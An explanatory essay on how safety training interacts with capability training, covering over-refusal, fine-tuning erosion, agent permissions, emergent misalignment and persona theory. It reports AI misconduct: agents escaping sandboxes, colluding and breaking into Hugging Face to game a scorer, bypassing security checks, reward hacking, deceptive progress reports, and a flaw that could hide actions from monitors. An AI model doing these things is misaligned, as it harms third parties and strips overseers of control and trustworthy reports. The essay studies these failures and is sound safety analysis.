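Safety training can fail by causing over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program because the word "kill" looks dangerous. This makes the model less useful without preventing any harm. Xie and colleagues found that ten safety examples can be enough to cause over-refusal.

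A common reply is that over-refusal is a failure of judgment, and judgment is a capability. A better model should be able to tell the two kinds of request apart and so become more helpful and more harmless together. A simple calculation shows what is right about this. Suppose that answering a harmless request is worth 1 point, answering a harmful one costs 4, and refusing is worth nothing. If the model puts the chance of harm at h, the expected value of answering is

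(1 − h) − 4h = 1 − 5h

so it should answer whenever h is below 0.2. Now take a batch of suspicious-looking requests, 30% of which are harmful. A model that can't tell them apart has to refuse them all. A better model might see that two-thirds of them have only a 5% chance of being harmful and the rest an 80% chance. It can answer the first group and refuse the second, which means answering about 90% of the harmless requests and refusing about 89% of the harmful ones.

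But the judgment is useful only because harmful answers lose 4 points. If training rewards every answer that does what the user wants, answering earns 1 point whatever the request, and the best policy is to answer everything. General training can make a model better at recognising harm, but the model has no reason to refuse unless a developer also penalises harmful answers.

Bai and colleagues found evidence of such judgment in their models' internal states. They scored each prompt by how far the model's internal state was from its states on ordinary requests for help. The best version of this score, which used no harmful examples, ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 85% of the time. Using ten harmful examples raised this to 94%, and larger models generally did better. The score could partly reflect style, since people trying to provoke a model may write differently from people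 who want help. Models that carried this information could still be easy to lead into harmful responses.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a case in which a developer supplied the missing part as an instruction. When the system prompt included a policy on refusals, Grok 4 reasoned about the policy explicitly and refused far more harmful requests. xAI says the reasoning also made refusals more precise, limiting them to requests with a clear intent to do harm. Grok 4's ability to reason helped it apply the policy, but it had refused much less without one.

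Results from recent Claude models suggest that over-refusal and harmful compliance can fall at the same time. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 responded harmlessly to a high share of harmful requests, had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and cooperated with misuse less than any other model the company tested. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's figures for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of malicious coding requests, compared with 83.31% for Opus 4.6. Its success rate on harmless and dual-use requests (those with both good and bad uses) was roughly unchanged, at 92.75%.

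This doesn't always happen. Anthropic reports that, on cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious ones much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. In terms of the calculation above, this looks more like a lower threshold for refusing than better judgment. Sonnet 5 also did worse on alignment measures than Anthropic's more capable recent models. That fits the idea that capability helps, but the models' safety training may also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability.

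Earlier safety-trained models were not reliably safe either. Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in the summer of 2025 and was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except OpenAI's o3.

A model can also cause harm by being too helpful with a request that it is right to accept. Anthropic found that Opus 5's advice on reducing the harm from risky activities was sometimes longer and more detailed than it should have been. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also caught occasional attempts by the model to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and each was made to finish the user's task. A test that counts refusals would miss this kind of harm because the requests themselves were acceptable.

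## Does further training for ability weaken safety?

Training often continues after a model has learned to refuse harmful requests. A company might fine-tune the model on company documents, and the model's developer might train it to reason at greater length or to work alone for days. Nobody intends this training to make the model less safe, but it changes the parameters its refusals depend on. The model can then start answering questions it used to refuse and, if it works as an agent, take actions nobody authorized.

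### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets could make a model refuse harmful requests less reliably, though harmful data did more damage. Providers' existing safeguards restricted what a model did in use, but they didn't cover customers who could change the model itself by fine-tuning it.

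Further training for ability can weaken safety, which is the reverse of the alignment tax. Fine-tuning on maths can damage refusals because the examples contain no dangerous requests. Refusals may be especially easy to lose, since Lin and colleagues found that a tuned model differs from its base most near the start of a response, where refusals usually begin. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. If fine-tuning on thousands of direct answers divided those odds by 20, the model would refuse 49% of the time.

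Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that earlier studies of safety erosion chose their training settings rather arbitrarily and often didn't check whether the model had become any better at its task. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on tasks with checkable answers and selected the most accurate version of each, as a real user probably would. They then asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions and used Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge the responses. The table shows the share it judged harmful.

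| Model | Before fine-tuning | After maths problems | After multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.39% | 11.23% | 10.65% |
| Llama 8B | 5.11% | 6.93% | 6.51% |
| Qwen 4B | 27.01% | 8.46% | 48.74% |
| Qwen 8B | 6.80% | 7.03% | 35.76% |

Every model became more accurate at the task it trained on. After training on the maths problems, three of them gave slightly more harmful responses, while Qwen 4B gave far fewer. After training on the science questions, both Qwen models lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, which made them appear dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the responses and found that models trained to answer with a single letter had begun to answer safety questions that way too. Llama Guard classified many of these letters as unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful instructions.

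The same loss could also make a model look safer than it is. A fairer judge would mark a reply of "B" as harmless, but the model hasn't refused anything, and it might comply if another prompt got it to write full sentences again. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always measuring how coherent the responses are, and perhaps rewriting the safety questions in the format the model will receive in use.

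Results conflicted even when the responses were coherent. After fine-tuning on maths, Llama 8B looked safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. When Llama 1B was fine-tuned on general instructions, harmful responses became less common between the first and fifth pass through the data, but compliance, measured by a separate judge, increased. Both results could be right, because a model can respond to a dangerous question by explaining the risks. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then recovered, for reasons the researchers don't know, so a study that stopped early would report a larger loss of safety.

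These results show that the size of the effect, and even its direction, can depend on the model, the task and the test. They don't overturn the earlier finding, because all four models were small and the researchers used only low-rank training, which tends to change a model less. A model that gets better at a harmless task may still become less safe, so anyone who fine-tunes a model has to test its safety again.

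### Training models to reason

The change was much larger for s1.1-32B, the reasoning model in which Huang and colleagues measured the safety tax. Training a Qwen model into s1.1-32B raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, and they concluded that the model had gained reasoning ability at the expense of safety.

The comparison doesn't show that reasoning was the cause, though. The model learned by imitating written solutions, so it had also been through another round of fine-tuning that wasn't aimed at safety. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to fine-tune the same Qwen model on equally long texts that don't teach reasoning and, separately, on reasoning examples mixed with refusals.

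Better reasoning does not always make a model less safe. Lee and colleagues cite a study that found a negative correlation between reasoning ability and safety, but when they tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, before adding any safety training, the better reasoners gave harmful responses less often. The harmful-response rates below are averages over three sets of prompts.

| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful responses |
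|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.0% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.5% | 29.8% |

The table shows that strong reasoning and fewer harmful answers can occur in the same model. Because these models differ in size, it can't show how reasoning training affected any one of them.

Lee and colleagues suspect that a model which complies with harmful requests can still recognise that they are harmful, but that its tendency to follow instructions masks this ability. Their THINKSAFE method supports the idea: training the smallest model on refusals it wrote itself reduced its harmful responses from 62.6% to 37.4%, without a stronger model to teach it what was dangerous. Reasoning training may therefore weaken a model's default to refuse more than its ability to recognise harm.

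Reinforcement learning can also strengthen refusals if developers reward them. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), a Qwen3 model trained with a safety reward refused more often, in nearly every category of harm, than either the original model or a version fine-tuned on safety examples. Some of the extra refusals could be refusals of harmless requests, but the result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes models unsafe regardless of what it rewards.

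Capability training can also make safety harder to measure. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run focused on capabilities. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. If a model misbehaved in 10% of runs when it didn't suspect a test and in 2% when it did, the same rise in awareness would lower the measured rate of misbehaviour from 9.8% to 8.4%, although the model would be no safer in real use.

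### Permission to act

An agent can cause harm without saying anything harmful. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, give the example of a command to delete a user's account. The command contains no dangerous information, and the same words can be right or wrong depending on whether the agent has permission. They write the condition for staying within limits as

auth(a) ⊆ A

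where auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority the user granted. If a user asks an agent to tidy one folder, A might cover reading and moving the files in that folder. An agent that also deletes old backups elsewhere has exceeded it, even if the user ends up with a tidy folder.

Counting refusals doesn't show whether a model uses more authority than a request needs. Li and Zhao cite a study in which leading models kept to the minimum necessary authority less than 15% of the time, though nobody was trying to trick them. They explain that broad tools often need fewer details from the agent than narrow ones, so the more powerful tool is often easier to use.

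Training for long tasks gives an agent more chances to exceed its authority. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In one test, the researchers told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the public project it was working on had instructions to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions, spending an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its environment before posting the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, so their lack of persistence was part of what had kept them within their limits.

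In another test, the model worked around a security check that had blocked it, openly explaining what it was doing. OpenAI paused access to the model and found that its safety tests for shorter tasks had missed these failures. Each step in a long task can look acceptable even when the user would not have approved the result.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case came to light in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including an internal research model, without the full safeguards it uses for customers. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to communicate and to reach the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

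Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to make the scorer pass them anyway.

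The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already cheated to get the answer they needed to submit, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. According to OpenAI, their further efforts could not have improved their scores.

Lack of understanding doesn't explain this behaviour very well. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90% of those active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. A few refused. One wrote that the group's activity was clearly unethical and left, while others objected to particular tactics.

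### Missing safety or flawed rewards?

The incident may have happened because OpenAI trained the model to be capable and persistent without training it well enough to respect limits. Or the training may have rewarded the model for breaking limits.

OpenAI found some evidence of the latter when it reviewed its training records. During a run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files or scoring code and probed the limits of their tools. The training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have contributed to what happened in July. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original, copied it and earned a high reward. The agent had considered in its reasoning whether this was allowed before going ahead.

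If the reward counts only finished tasks, it also discourages stopping. On an impossible task, honest work and stopping both earn zero, so any chance of a successful cheat is worth more. Developers can reward the model for stopping, but rewarding it every time can lead it to give up on solvable tasks. Suppose that finishing a task earns 1 point and stopping always earns 0.3. A model with a 20% chance of solving a hard but solvable task would earn 0.2 points on average by working on it, so it does better by giving up.

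Now suppose stopping earns the 0.3 only if the task is broken. If the model thinks there is a 5% chance of that, stopping is worth 0.015 and the model should keep working. If it is 90% sure that another task is broken, stopping is worth 0.27, more than honest work that will almost certainly fail. But a cheat that works half the time is worth 0.5, so the developers also have to detect and penalise cheating. They also need to know which tasks are broken. This is difficult because a task that no model has solved may just be very hard.

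Flawed rewards probably don't explain everything. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began with legitimate training in teamwork, which the agents generalised to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Wijk and colleagues report that some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. That would be odd if the agents pursued only their own scores, but it could follow from a more general habit of helping other agents.

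The instructions and software a model ran with also mattered. In later tests of the same kind, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with those used for ChatGPT. The model was therefore capable of much of the safer behaviour but didn't show it by default. Similarly, the base models answered safely when a prompt described a careful assistant, although the prompt alone may not explain the whole difference in OpenAI's tests.

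The claim that training reinforced the cheating rests on OpenAI's own review, because Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't cover the earlier incidents in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such causes, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the misbehaviour, and to assess whether a developer's remedies would address it. Rewarding cheating might also lead to unrelated kinds of misbehaviour, which is the concern behind research on emergent misalignment.

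Both readings count against the claim that training for usefulness makes a model safe. An automatic check can determine perfectly whether a program works without measuring whether the agent did only what it had permission to do. Making the check reject cheats would remove one reason to break the rules, but the agent would still have to learn to respect limits that slow down honest work.

### Teaching an agent to stay within its limits

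After the incident, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that score how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished, and that reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also began building training tasks in which other agents pass on unauthorised instructions, or the agent finds new tools or exposed passwords and must still keep to its original task and permissions.

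Part of this training improves a model's ability to remember instructions. OpenAI had found that its models became worse at this during long tasks, and that training a model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. This supports the safety claim, since a model can't obey a limit it has forgotten. But better memory wouldn't have been enough in July, when agents wrote down that they were exceeding their task and carried on.

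In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that the model had improved at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task. But it also kept going without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment.

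Persistence trades off against asking permission because an agent that stops to ask more often will finish less by itself. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to say accurately what it had or hadn't done. The trade-off doesn't explain this, since an agent can work through every obstacle and still write an honest report. A flawed reward could produce dishonest reports, for example if graders gave high marks to claims of success they couldn't check, but OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause when it shelved the model. None of the press accounts gives test scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was.

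A different model prompted the September training pause. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a research agent that was supposed to train offline but reached a public chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access and that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

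OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6.1, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that Astra's documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. This makes the model more helpful, but the article gives no results for the problems that had held back GPT-6.1.

Li and Zhao doubt that training can solve the problem. They argue that the text an agent reads often doesn't show what the user has authorized, so no amount of training on that text can teach the agent to stay within those limits. Training against malicious instructions can also backfire. They cite a model that learned to react to suspicious wording and then carried out an innocently worded request for a harmful deletion, which it had refused before the training. Models with this kind of training also failed at the first step of 47% to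 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% without it.

Li and Zhao's argument works best when nobody has told the agent what it may do. In July, agents had enough information to describe their own actions as outside the task, so training could at least have taught them to act on that information. But Li and Zhao's main proposal doesn't require the stronger claim. They want a separate program to hold the list of permissions and check every action against it, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

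Such a barrier can fail. The agents in July got through OpenAI's by finding flaws that nobody knew about. METR and Redwood later found several more weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes at the time of The Straits Times' report.

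By November, OpenAI was using both approaches. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. During training, however, OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

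## Does training one behaviour change the model's character as a whole?

Researchers have repeatedly found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. An agent rewarded for cheating on coding tests, for example, may also become more deceptive or hostile in conversations unrelated to code. Newer experiments suggest that good behaviour can spread too. A leading explanation for both is that a model writes as a character, or persona, and that training on one behaviour changes that character.

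### One character out of many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out this idea in detail and credit it to many earlier writers. To predict text well, a base model has to predict how different people behave. In one of their examples, a man's former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to track what each of them wants and knows. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to write as many characters, including real people, fictional villains and the AIs of science fiction. Post-training elicits one character, the Assistant, and refines it.

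On this account, the network differs from the character as a novelist differs from a murderer in her novel. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's values and preferences, even if it is a mistake to attribute them to the network.

The theory predicts how training on an example will generalise. Ask what sort of character would give this response to this prompt, and training should make the Assistant more like that character. In the simplest version, fine-tuning works like updating beliefs on evidence:

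new odds = old odds × (chance that a careful character responds this way) / (chance that a malicious one does)

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is careful rather than malicious. In a training example, a user asks for ordinary code and the response contains a hidden security flaw. A careful character would write such a response 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. One such example cuts the odds to about 2 to 1, and a second cuts them to about 1 to 25. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, both characters would probably have written it, and the odds would barely change. This calculation simplifies real fine-tuning, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this account is too strong for the evidence.

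The second half of the example corresponds to a real technique called inoculation prompting. When researchers add an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. This suggests that the misalignment comes from what the code implies about its writer, rather than from the code itself.

Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the 19th century. Models can also learn a behaviour from descriptions of it. Researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI called Pangolin responds in German, and the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although the training had included no examples of this.

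Marks and colleagues also cite outputs that assistants don't appear to have been trained to produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. The paperclips almost certainly came from pretraining text, but this is weak evidence of what the model would do, because the researchers had supplied the premise of a secret goal.

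### Finding the characters in the network

If post-training selects a character that already exists, the base model should contain something like it. Anthropic describes a study that looked for this in three open models by recording each model's internal states as it played 275 characters. The characters differed most in how much they resembled an assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end of this "Assistant Axis" and ghosts and hermits at the other. The base versions the team checked had a very similar axis, associated with therapists, consultants and coaches.

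Pushing a model's internal states away from the assistant end of the axis made it more likely to take on other identities and invent a human past. Keeping the states within their normal range roughly halved harmful responses to prompts that assign the model a role to get around its refusals, without lowering its scores on capability tests. The models also drifted along the axis during ordinary conversations, so post-training selects a character without fixing it in place. Coding kept them close to the Assistant, but emotional or philosophical conversations moved them away from it, and in one simulated conversation a model that had drifted encouraged a user's delusions.

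Some outside evidence supports this. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect emotion in the internal states of base models as accurately as in those of instruction-tuned ones. But Marks and colleagues warn of a bias in this line of research. Features that a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns later. If so, researchers would mostly find the features that support the theory.

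Some model behaviour doesn't look like that of any character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then immediately corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limits, just as a character in a novel may get a fact wrong because the author doesn't know it. That is plausible, but it makes a theory already supported by human-like behaviour hard to refute, because strange behaviour can be attributed to those limits. The theory's predictions about training are a better test, because they could turn out to be wrong.

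### Does anything besides the persona drive behaviour?

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. At one extreme, the network may have its own goals and play the Assistant only to further them. At the other, it may have no goals and run the character as an operating system runs a program.

There are also possibilities in between. Suppose developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could write as a character who knows the results and lies about them, or switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the user still gets a misleading answer, but no character is lying, so someone who checked the Assistant's honesty might find nothing wrong.

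The evidence doesn't settle this question. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. A network with its own hidden goals would presumably pursue them outside chats too, but Marks and colleagues see little sign of that.

A coin-flip experiment is harder to reconcile with the operating-system view. In the prompt, a user promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 either a harmless probability problem or a request for help poisoning a city's water, depending on the flip. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave the two about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected the text even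 though the model was writing the user's words. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. Either way, post-training did more than add a new character to an otherwise unchanged predictor.

The persona may also explain less of a model's behaviour as the amount of reinforcement learning grows. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a persona. Marks and colleagues write that their theory didn't seem to become less accurate during 2025, when post-training expanded a lot, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

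### Refusals in base models

In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested whether safety training is what makes models refuse dangerous requests. They gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models and their chat versions.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 48% | 3% |
| Chat models | 90% | 3% |

The base models already distinguished the two kinds of request fairly well. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, applied to a disposition instead of a skill.

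The models may have learned to refuse from text produced by other assistants. Two of the three were pretrained after ChatGPT's release, and readers of the post pointed out that their developers may have filtered the data or added synthetic text. The third, LLaMA 1, was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT, and it also refused about half of the harmful requests. In a later check, Pythia, another model with older and better-documented data, refused 13%. So a model can learn some reluctance without seeing ChatGPT refuse. One reader suggested that the models refused because the prompts labelled the speaker an assistant, and a base model would probably expect an assistant to have more scruples than a henchman. This explanation fits the persona theory.

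The exact refusal rates don't mean much, because the researchers counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot", and small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes. A model that refuses half of all dangerous requests is also still unsafe.

### Changing the character before post-training

If the Assistant draws on AI characters in pretraining text, developers should be able to improve it by changing that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one version on ordinary data and another on data with most text about AI removed. The other two used ordinary data plus synthetic stories, articles and papers (about 1% of the total), which showed AIs behaving badly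 in high-stakes situations for one version and well for the other.

To measure alignment, the researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations from one set of questions, which was based on articles about AI safety. The researchers kept a second set, based on textbooks, out of the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

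| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to questions they didn't cover. Removing text about AI helped much less. The bad examples made little difference, and none on the textbook questions.

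A model choosing at random between two options would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may not reflect a strong tendency either way. The experiment is therefore better evidence that pretraining can create a good disposition than that ordinary web text creates a bad one. Scores did fall after filtering, though, which suggests that ordinary web text does some harm.

All four versions then went through the same post-training, first on about 2 million conversations and then with preference training. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs. However, the safety data in post-training mostly covered misuse and toxicity, while the test questions covered deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at deception and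 power-seeking might have narrowed the gap.

Unexpectedly, after post-training, the version trained on text about badly behaved AIs was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. If so, a model doesn't simply copy the AIs described in its training data.

Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, and scores on seven capability tests fell by just 2 to 4 points on average. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that a finished assistant applied values it had learned from pretraining alone, but that the drop in misalignment depended on post-training data that matched the character in the pretraining text.

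### How bad behaviour spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues accidentally discovered emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws in response to simple programming requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world when asked about unrelated topics. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and that training on secure code didn't cause it. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

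Later work has looked for the mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal states that exist before fine-tuning and are common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also made misalignment worse. The persona theory would predict this, because someone who misbehaves in several fields is more likely to have a bad character than someone who misbehaves in one.

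*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features back to web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on requests and responses built from the same content did. This makes sense if the training has to teach the model something about the Assistant. Villainous replies to a user portray the Assistant, rather than a character in a story, as the villain.

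*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that the persona explanation relies too heavily on complicated manipulations of internal states that researchers define subjectively. This is a fair objection to the experiments that block or add directions, but not to the security-course comparison, which measured only behaviour. The change in character is also less complete than the word "persona" suggests. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied a lot from question to question, and that a model's internal states before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

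Insecure code is an artificial case, because someone has to choose to train on it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) showed that the same thing can happen during reinforcement learning like that used for real products. According to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, MacDiarmid's team gave models information about reward hacks and then trained them on tasks that could be hacked. At about the same point in training as the models learned to exploit the rewards, they began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. Inoculation prompting reduced this wider misbehaviour here as well, which supports a causal link that the timing alone wouldn't establish.

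This matters more for developers than the insecure code does, because a model could become misaligned without anyone intending it. A few coding tasks with carelessly written tests might be enough, if the model learns from them that the Assistant is the sort of character who cheats.

### How good behaviour spreads

In 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to produce the opposite effect. They listed fifteen beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks, and had a language model write realistic conversations to test these traits in twelve fields. In one, a user planning a post about turmeric can't find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier, and a good reply retracts the claim. In another, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, and a good reply avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearances.

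Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the traits. They gave a comparison model the same amount of training on the ordinary mix alone. They tested both models on 53 evaluations that other people or teams had designed separately, covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health.

The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of the 53 evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant. The model did significantly worse on three evaluations, and the paper doesn't name them, so a developer can't tell whether the losses were trivial or important.

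In one version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations, with an average gain of 11.3 points, and did significantly worse on one. On coding problems with no honest solution, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Giving careful medical advice doesn't teach a model to handle impossible coding problems, so the training must have changed something more general. However, its 3.7-point gain on a test of broad misalignment like the one Betley and colleagues used could have been due to chance.

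### What the reward has to reward

Another control bears directly on the claim that training for usefulness makes a model safe. Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the beneficial traits. On ten representative evaluations, this model did not improve significantly over the comparison model, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven.

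This is about as clean a test of the claim as anyone has published, because the two models had the same conversations, training method and starting point, and differed only in what the graders rewarded. A model can evidently work through thousands of situations that call for honesty and caution without becoming more honest or cautious, if it is rewarded only for being helpful. The result doesn't rule out a small effect, and the starting model had presumably already learned some good behaviour.

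After the training, the model also scored 4.7 points higher on GPQA, the science test, and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test, while its instruction following stayed about the same. This would be an alignment bonus, but it is odd that conversations about good conduct should improve software engineering so much, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Some of the safety gains came from refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. To check whether this explained the results, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases where both models answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

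But seven of those 20 evaluations measured traits the model had trained on. Leaving them out lowers the average gain to about 0.06. On a test of scheming and one of deceptive reasoning, the difference between the two models almost disappears. Refusals may therefore account for much of the improvement in the behaviours that most worry safety researchers, though refusing can also be the right response in such tests.

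The trained model may also have recognised some of the tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, where this is less likely. It did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gain is probably real but smaller in ordinary use than the headline figure suggests. The published error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, so another run could give a different result.

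### Whether good training lasts

The team then tried to undo the good behaviour by fine-tuning the model to give bad medical advice, and did the same to a model that hadn't yet been through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far the scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.35 | 0.31 |
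| Health, professional version | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Broad misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

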